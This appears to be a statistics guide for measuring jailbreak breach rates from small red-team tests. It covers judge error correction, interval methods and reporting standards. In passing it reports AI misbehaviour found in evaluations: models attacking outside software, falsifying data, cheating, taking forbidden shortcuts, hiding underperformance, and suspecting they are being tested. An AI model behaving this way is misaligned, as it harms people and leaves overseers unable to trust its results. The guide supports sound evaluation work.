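The last row is plausible. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions in real use, and found that the judge caught only about 20% of the defects. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen estimate for that batch is zero or below, because the formula can only rescale flags and there were none. The 20% refers to patterns of defects, not single conversation turns, so it is only a rough guide to how many individual failures such a judge would miss.

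After a clean test, people should read a random sample of the replies the judge did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed breaches.

### How much results change with the judge

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how far the scores from Garak can be trusted. Garak is an open-source program that sends many kinds of attack to a model and scores the replies, mostly by matching words and patterns. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models and had a second judge, the language model Grok-4.1, score the same replies. The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, on more than half in six, and on 97% in one.

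A third model, GPT-5.2, then checked both judges in the 22 unstable categories. It agreed with Garak's own scoring on 72% of replies and with Grok on 89%, though Garak did better in four categories. GPT-5.2 agreed with a human reader on only 93% of 200 replies, so the 89% is not a direct measure of accuracy.

Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33 percentage points depending on the judge. They calculated these ranges by adding and subtracting the share of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The rate would move that far only if every disagreement went in the same direction, so the range is a worst case and not a 95% interval. Still, it is comparable to the uncertainty from a sample of 20, and unlike that uncertainty, it doesn't shrink with more trials.

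*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labelers. It ran five attack methods on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and had people label 6,642 replies that the automated judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. The labelers considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's own judge was right only 45% of the time on replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests.

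The sample contained only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged as breaches, so it left out the many plain refusals that any judge would score correctly. Other judges may share StrongREJECT's weaknesses and so look worse here than they would on all replies. These figures therefore don't show that judges are near chance on red-team results in general, or how many breaches StrongREJECT missed. They are strong evidence, though, that a flag from an automated judge needs checking before anyone counts it as a breach.

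Correcting for judge errors matters most when an attack keeps trying until a reply is flagged. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless replies, 1,000 harmless replies have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N seemed to be the strongest attack but became the weakest after a correction for false flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges is less reliable, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

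Judges can also distort a comparison between systems if they make different kinds of mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both with a true breach rate of 50%. If the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, the observed breach rate averages 46%. With 90% and 70% on the second, it averages 60%. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to correct a breach rate.

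### Uncertainty about the judge

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves proportions from a limited number of replies that people have labeled, so an interval for p should include their uncertainty too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. If f is the flagged rate in n trials, and people have labeled m₀ harmless replies and m₁ breaches to calibrate the judge, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

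√(f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The first term under the square root is the chance variation in the red-team test, and the other two come from the calibration data. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary results to each count, as Agresti and Coull did, and shift the center of the interval slightly.

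For the example with 5 flags in 100, this method gives an upper limit of 8.7% if the team knows the judge's error rates exactly. The limit rises to 9.4% if the judge's 96% specificity was measured on 100 harmless replies and its 90% sensitivity on 50 breaches, and to 11.1% if the samples were 25 and 20. The lower limit is zero in all three cases. When p is small, uncertainty about sensitivity has almost no weight in the formula, so a team that wants to correct a low flagged rate should mostly label harmless replies. After a clean test, the team needs labeled breaches instead.

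A small calibration set can account for most of the uncertainty in a corrected rate. Edwards and colleagues give an example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from the study that measured the test's specificity, which included only 32 people without HIV. If the test's error rates had been known exactly, the standard error would have been about 1.6 points.

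A judge with a perfect calibration score may still make errors. If it catches all of 12 labeled breaches, the exact one-sided 95% lower limit on its sensitivity is only 77.9%. The Wald-style term for sensitivity would wrongly be zero here, just as the Wald interval has zero width when no breaches are observed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this problem by putting a Jeffreys prior on the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, then drawing 200,000 random values of each. In its example, an automated scorer had found a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two conditions. The correction reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

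All these methods assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the red-team test as on the calibration data. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the share of breaches differs between the two, so a team can collect extra breaches for calibration. But the estimate becomes biased if sensitivity or specificity changes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judge accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the subject of the request. The calibration data should therefore come from the same system and attacks as the test. With only 20 trials, people can read every reply, which makes the correction unnecessary, though the readers may still disagree.

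## Comparing and reporting small-sample breach rates

Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two systems, such as the current and earlier versions of a model, are equally safe, though people often read them that way. The intervals can overlap even when equal breach rates don't fit the data.

Suppose a red team makes 20 independent attempts on each of two systems and finds 7 breaches in the first and 1 in the second. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 18.1% to 56.7% and from 0.9% to 23.6%, so they overlap between 18.1% and 23.6%. But if both true rates were in that range, chance must have raised the first count and lowered the second, which is less likely than either one alone. A 95% interval for the difference between the rates, from 4.9 to 52.1 percentage points, excludes zero.

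The overlap check is too strict because it adds the two margins of error, whereas independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In large samples with equal margins, the intervals separate only when the observed rates differ by more than twice the margin, but a gap of about 1.41 times the margin is enough to reject equal rates. Requiring the intervals to separate therefore lowers the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.6%. Separate intervals are good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't settle whether the rates differ.

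Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 936 office tasks and counted those in which an agent sent private information to someone who shouldn't have it. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework leaked on 32.5% of tasks, with a Wilson interval of 29.6% to 35.5%. GPT-6 Astra in the OpenClaw framework leaked on 36.9%, with an interval of 33.8% to 40.0%. The two intervals overlap, but if all the results are independent, the calculated interval for the difference is 0.1 to 8.7 points, which excludes zero.

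### Newcombe's interval

Robert Newcombe published a method in 1998 that builds an interval for the difference from the two Wilson intervals. If q₁ and q₂ are the observed rates, l₁ and l₂ their lower Wilson limits, and u₁ and u₂ their upper ones, then

lower limit = (q₁ − q₂) − √((q₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − q₂)²)

upper limit = (q₁ − q₂) + √((u₁ − q₁)² + (q₂ − l₂)²)

The true difference is smaller than the observed one if the first true rate is lower than observed or the second is higher. The lower limit for the difference therefore uses the distance from q₁ down to its own lower limit and the distance from q₂ up to its own upper limit. For 7 and 1 breaches in 20, these distances are 16.9 and 18.6 points, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 25.1. Subtracting this from the observed difference of 30 points gives a lower limit of 4.9 points.

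Like the Wald interval for a single rate, the Wald interval for a difference can shrink to zero width. If two systems each have no breaches in 20 trials, it runs from 0 to 0, which implies certainty that their breach rates are identical. Newcombe's interval runs from −16.1 to 16.1 percentage points, so one system could still be considerably weaker than the other.

Agresti and Coull report a simpler method, which adds four imaginary observations before applying the Wald formula. This greatly improves the interval, but its coverage is far above the confidence level when both rates are near 0% or 100%. Newcombe's method is the better default for red teams because two well-defended systems will both have breach rates near 0%.

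### Three runs in ten against six in ten

AISI tests whether AI models can carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. In 2026, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a later version did so in 6 of 10. These figures come from a secondary source, Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, which labels the 6-of-10 result only as "reported". Here a completed attack counts as a breach, and the arithmetic is the same.

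The success rate doubled, but Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from −11.8 to 60.1 percentage points, so the results are consistent with a large improvement, no change, or a modest decline.

Fisher's exact test asks how surprising the split would be if the two versions were equally capable. There were 9 completions in 20 runs. If the version made no difference, any 9 of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the successful ones. The chance that 3 or fewer of them fall among the first version's ten runs is

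(10 + 450 + 5,400 + 25,200) / 167,960 = 18.5%

The denominator is the number of ways to choose 9 runs from 20, and the four terms count the choices that give the first version 0, 1, 2 or 3 completions. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.37, so a gap this large would not be unusual between two equally capable versions.

The Bayesian approach starts with a posterior distribution for each version's rate. With uniform priors, these are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(7, 5). Bowyer and colleagues provide code that draws 2,000 random values from each posterior, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Here it runs from about −13 to 60 points, close to Newcombe's. The later version has the higher rate in 90% of the pairs, so the estimated probability that its true rate is higher is 90%.

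A probability of 90% sounds like much stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.37, although both come from the same 20 runs. They differ partly because the p-value counts differences in both directions and the probability counts only one. The rest of the gap comes from the priors. Bowyer and colleagues cite Patricia Altham's proof that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with extreme priors, one favoring perfect performance for one model and the other complete failure for the second model. If these priors favor the earlier version, the probability that the later one is better drops to 81.5%. The remaining 18.5% is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

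The table applies all three methods to this example and to two pairs of 20-trial tests. All the figures are calculated.

| Results | Newcombe 95% interval, points | Bayesian 95% interval, points | Probability that the higher rate is really higher | Fisher p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 20 and 1 in 20 | −11.0 to 31.4 | −10 to 29 | 83% | 0.60 |
| 7 in 20 and 1 in 20 | 4.9 to 52.1 | 4 to 50 | 99% | 0.044 |
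| 6 in 10 and 3 in 10 | −11.8 to 60.1 | −13 to 60 | 90% | 0.37 |

The experiment in the last row is too small to show that the two versions of Mythos are equally capable. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test would detect the difference in only about 12% of experiments this size. AISI would need about 49 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The ten runs do show that the later version can finish the attack. It did so six times, and the Clopper-Pearson lower limit on its success rate is 26.2%. Someone planning defenses against such attacks may care more about this than about the size of the improvement.

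### Testing both systems on the same attacks

Much of the variation in breach counts comes from the attacks, because some prompts are stronger than others. If each system gets its own set of prompts, one set may be stronger by chance. Using the same prompts on both systems removes this source of error.

Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on each of two systems and gets 10 breaches in system A and 4 in system B. If it used different prompts for each system, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.096. If it used the same prompts, it can compare the outcomes prompt by prompt with the exact version of McNemar's test. This test leaves out prompts that breached both systems or neither, since they don't favor either one. If the systems are equally weak, each remaining prompt is as likely to have breached only A as only B, so the test calculates the p-value as it would for tosses of a fair coin.

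| Breached both | Breached only A | Breached only B | Paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

In all three rows A has 10 breaches and B has 4, but the strength of the evidence for a difference between them varies. In the first row, every prompt that breached B also breached A, and the six prompts with different results breached only A. The estimated standard error of the difference is then 10.2 points, compared with 14.3 for separate sets of prompts. Without pairing, the team would need almost twice as many prompts per system to get the same precision. In the last row the systems fail on different prompts, and pairing makes the comparison less precise. Readers can't tell from the two totals which row applies, so a report should also give the number of prompts that breached both systems.

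Totals are sometimes enough to compare two models, even without the paired results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that an automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks led to flags for both models, but the paired p-value is about 0.0002 if none did and smaller if some did. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, though the monitor's errors could still explain it. The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI reports 53% fewer flags, and treating the flags as independent gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 69% fewer.

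### Simulations with two models

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons of two models. In the first version, each model answered a separate set of questions and had its own true success rate, with the same range of rates and sample sizes as before. They looked at the difference between the rates and the odds ratio, which is one model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), divided by the other's.

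The Wald interval for the difference had coverage far below its confidence level in small samples. An interval for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test always reached its confidence level but was too wide, especially with few questions, much like Clopper-Pearson for a single rate. The Bayesian intervals for both the difference and the odds ratio had coverage close to the confidence level at every sample size.

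In the second version, both models answered the same questions. For each question, Bowyer and colleagues drew two correlated random numbers, one per model, and counted a model as successful when its number was positive. The correlation varied between simulations, averaging one third, and was positive about 81% of the time, so in most simulations the models tended to agree more often than chance. None of the non-Bayesian methods they tried came close to the stated coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing, but consider the version that ignores it a reasonable, simpler substitute.

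These results are strong evidence against using the Wald interval for small comparisons, but weaker evidence that a team needs Bayesian methods, because the simulated rates again came from the priors that the Bayesian intervals assumed. Bowyer and colleagues didn't test Newcombe's interval. They acknowledge it is better than the Wald interval, but object that it is harder to implement and missing from standard software libraries. This is a minor obstacle, since a spreadsheet that can calculate Wilson limits needs only two more formulas.

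The simulated comparisons were also easier than most that red teams face. Two rates drawn uniformly between 0% and 100% differ by 33 points on average, while two versions of a well-defended system may differ by only one or two points.

### Are 100 to 500 prompts enough?

Small samples are common in published research too. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) argues that the usual sets of 100 to 500 harmful prompts are too small for reliable comparisons. Researchers often use only part of a set, and the paper lists evaluations with only 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts.

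In their example, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, giving a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. They derive the interval from a uniform prior, but the formula they print gives the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is slightly wider. They add that the true uncertainty is probably much larger, since a model's replies vary from run to run and real attacks don't resemble the prompts in the test set. In a published comparison by Guan and colleagues that they examined, key results would have been inconclusive at the 5% level with public datasets alone.

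Whether a prompt set is too small depends on the size of the difference in breach rates it needs to detect. The table gives the number of prompts needed per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. The calculation uses the normal approximation and assumes separate prompts for each system.

| True breach rates | Prompts needed per system |
|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 388 |
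| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |

Beyer and colleagues are therefore right about comparisons between similar attacks or between well-defended systems. A test with 500 prompts would usually miss a doubling of the breach rate from 1% to 2%. But 200 prompts are enough to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%, and large gaps take far fewer to detect. Using the same prompts on both systems usually reduces the number of prompts needed.

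The main argument for small sets is that they need less computing power. Beyer and colleagues note that, by default, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack runs the target model 256,000 times for each prompt. They accept that small experiments can show that an idea works. However, when each team picks its own subset, later researchers must rerun every earlier method for a fair comparison, so the field as a whole may use more computing power. They recommend using the full dataset or, where that takes too much computing power, a fixed subset that everyone shares.

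### What recent reports state

Readers can check an interval, or replace it with a better one, only if the report gives the counts and defines them. Recent practice varies widely, even within one document.

Guo and colleagues report more than most. They print the Wilson formula, give the number of tasks and name the AI model that judged the results. They define a leak precisely and report separately how many tasks leaked at least once in five runs. A person checked the judge on 50 tasks and agreed with it on 92% of them (interval 81.2% to 96.8%).

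But the 936 tasks are variations on 212 scenarios, an average of 4.4 each, and the Wilson formula treats them as independent. If results within a scenario tend to be similar, the intervals are too narrow. Accounting for this clustering could easily widen the interval for the difference between Opus 5 and Astra, 0.1 to 8.7 points, enough to include zero. Accounting for pairing could narrow it, since both agents ran the same tasks. Guo and colleagues also kept only tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked, so the rates apply to tasks already known to cause leaks.

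In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI gives 95% intervals for the share of known jailbreak prompts that each model refused, but the accompanying text doesn't include the formula or the number of prompts. OpenAI says it used Wilson intervals for its tests of whether models can hide deliberate underperformance. One test used 400 questions and another used 50 programming tasks, with three samples of each. The captions don't make clear whether OpenAI calculated the intervals from the number of questions or the number of samples. Using the number of samples would make the intervals too narrow if the three results for one question tend to agree.

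OpenAI reports some other results only as percentages. In an evaluation that offered models a forbidden shortcut, Sol tried it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that this zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every restriction, but the text doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't calculate an upper confidence limit for Astra's rate. In an evaluation with images, OpenAI describes Astra's worse score on hateful content as "not statistically significant" without naming the statistical test. With a small sample, even a serious decline could fail to reach significance.

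The clearest counts in the card come from outside testers. AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which Astra could attack outside software projects. It did so in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. If the samples are independent, Newcombe's interval for the difference is 8.9 to 14.8 percentage points. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. That gap is too large to be due to chance, but Apollo warned that Astra often suspected it was being tested, so its low rate is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

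News reports and short summaries often omit the counts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a count for GPT-5.4, 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), but only percentages for the other four models, from 7.8% to 12.6%. The Wilson interval calculated from the GPT-5.4 count is 11.3% to 17.5%. In a one-sentence summary from September 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, but gave no rates or counts.

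A missing denominator usually can't be worked out from a percentage, because several would fit. For example, the 9.1% that The Decoder gives for Claude Opus 4.7 would fit 4 in 44 runs or 40 in 440. The Wilson interval would be 3.6% to 21.2% in the first case and 6.7% to 12.1% in the second. Both pairs of counts are invented, and the real counts may be different.

| Result | Denominator | Interval | Trial |
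|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, private information leaked | 936 tasks | Wilson, with formula | One task |
| OpenAI, known jailbreaks | Not in the accompanying text | 95%, formula not named in the text | One prompt |
| OpenAI, hidden underperformance | 400 questions or 50 tasks, three samples each | Wilson | Question or sample, unclear |
| AISI's simulated attacks, in OpenAI's card | 499 and 500 | None | One sample |
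| Apollo's falsified data, in OpenAI's card | 10,000 and 100 | None | One run |
| AISI's cheating tests, in The Decoder | 475 for one model of five | None | One run |

### Standards for publishing a rate

The US National Center for Health Statistics has formal rules for deciding when a proportion is too unreliable to publish. Breach rates from small red-team tests would usually fail them.

One breach in 20 trials would fail because the sample is smaller than 30. Five in 100 would also fail. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 9.6 percentage points wide, nearly twice the observed rate, and the rules limit an interval of that size to 1.3 times the rate. Ten in 200 would narrowly fail at 1.32 times the rate, while 11 in 220 would pass. A team that expects a breach rate near 5% therefore needs more than 200 independent trials to meet this standard.

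The rule is useful for deciding what to put in a headline. "One breach in 20 attempts" describes a small test accurately, without the unwarranted precision of "a 5% breach rate." Red teams shouldn't use the rule to decide whether to disclose a breach, because a single breach can reveal a flaw that needs fixing.

AISI has also released open-source tools for some of these problems. HiBayES fits Bayesian models to results with several levels of grouping, such as repeated runs within tasks. Another tool, optstop, continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This saves computing power, but the results then influence the number of trials. Intervals are narrower when breaches are rare, so a rule based on width tends to stop sooner when the first trials happen to produce few breaches. Anyone who uses such a rule needs to report it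 with the result.

### A model report

A report of one breach in 20 can include everything a reader needs in a short paragraph. This one describes an imaginary test:

> We sent 20 jailbreak prompts to version 2.1 of the chatbot, with its usual filters on. Each trial was one prompt, sent once in a new conversation. We drew the prompts at random from a pool of 400, and no two were versions of the same prompt. We fixed the number of trials in advance, ran all 20 and excluded none. Two people graded every reply by the attached rule and agreed on all of them. One of the 20 trials was a breach. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the breach rate across the pool is 0.1% to 24.9%. We tested no other type of attack.

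Readers can use the counts to calculate any other interval they prefer. The description of a trial defines what the 20 refers to, and the statement about the pool makes clear that the interval covers more than these 20 prompts. If some prompts had been variations of others, the team would also need to report the number of groups and the results for each. The sentence about the fixed number of trials rules out early stopping, and the last sentence rules out the possibility that the team picked the worst result from several tests.

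If an AI model had judged the replies, the report would need to name the model and give its error rates and the number of labeled replies used to estimate them. A team that wants to make only a safety claim could commit in advance to a one-sided limit, and would then report "a one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 21.6%".

A comparison needs a few more facts. Suppose the previous version of the chatbot had three breaches on the same 20 prompts. The team could add:

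One prompt breached both versions, two breached only the old version, and 17 breached neither. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.50, so the result does not show whether the new version is safer.
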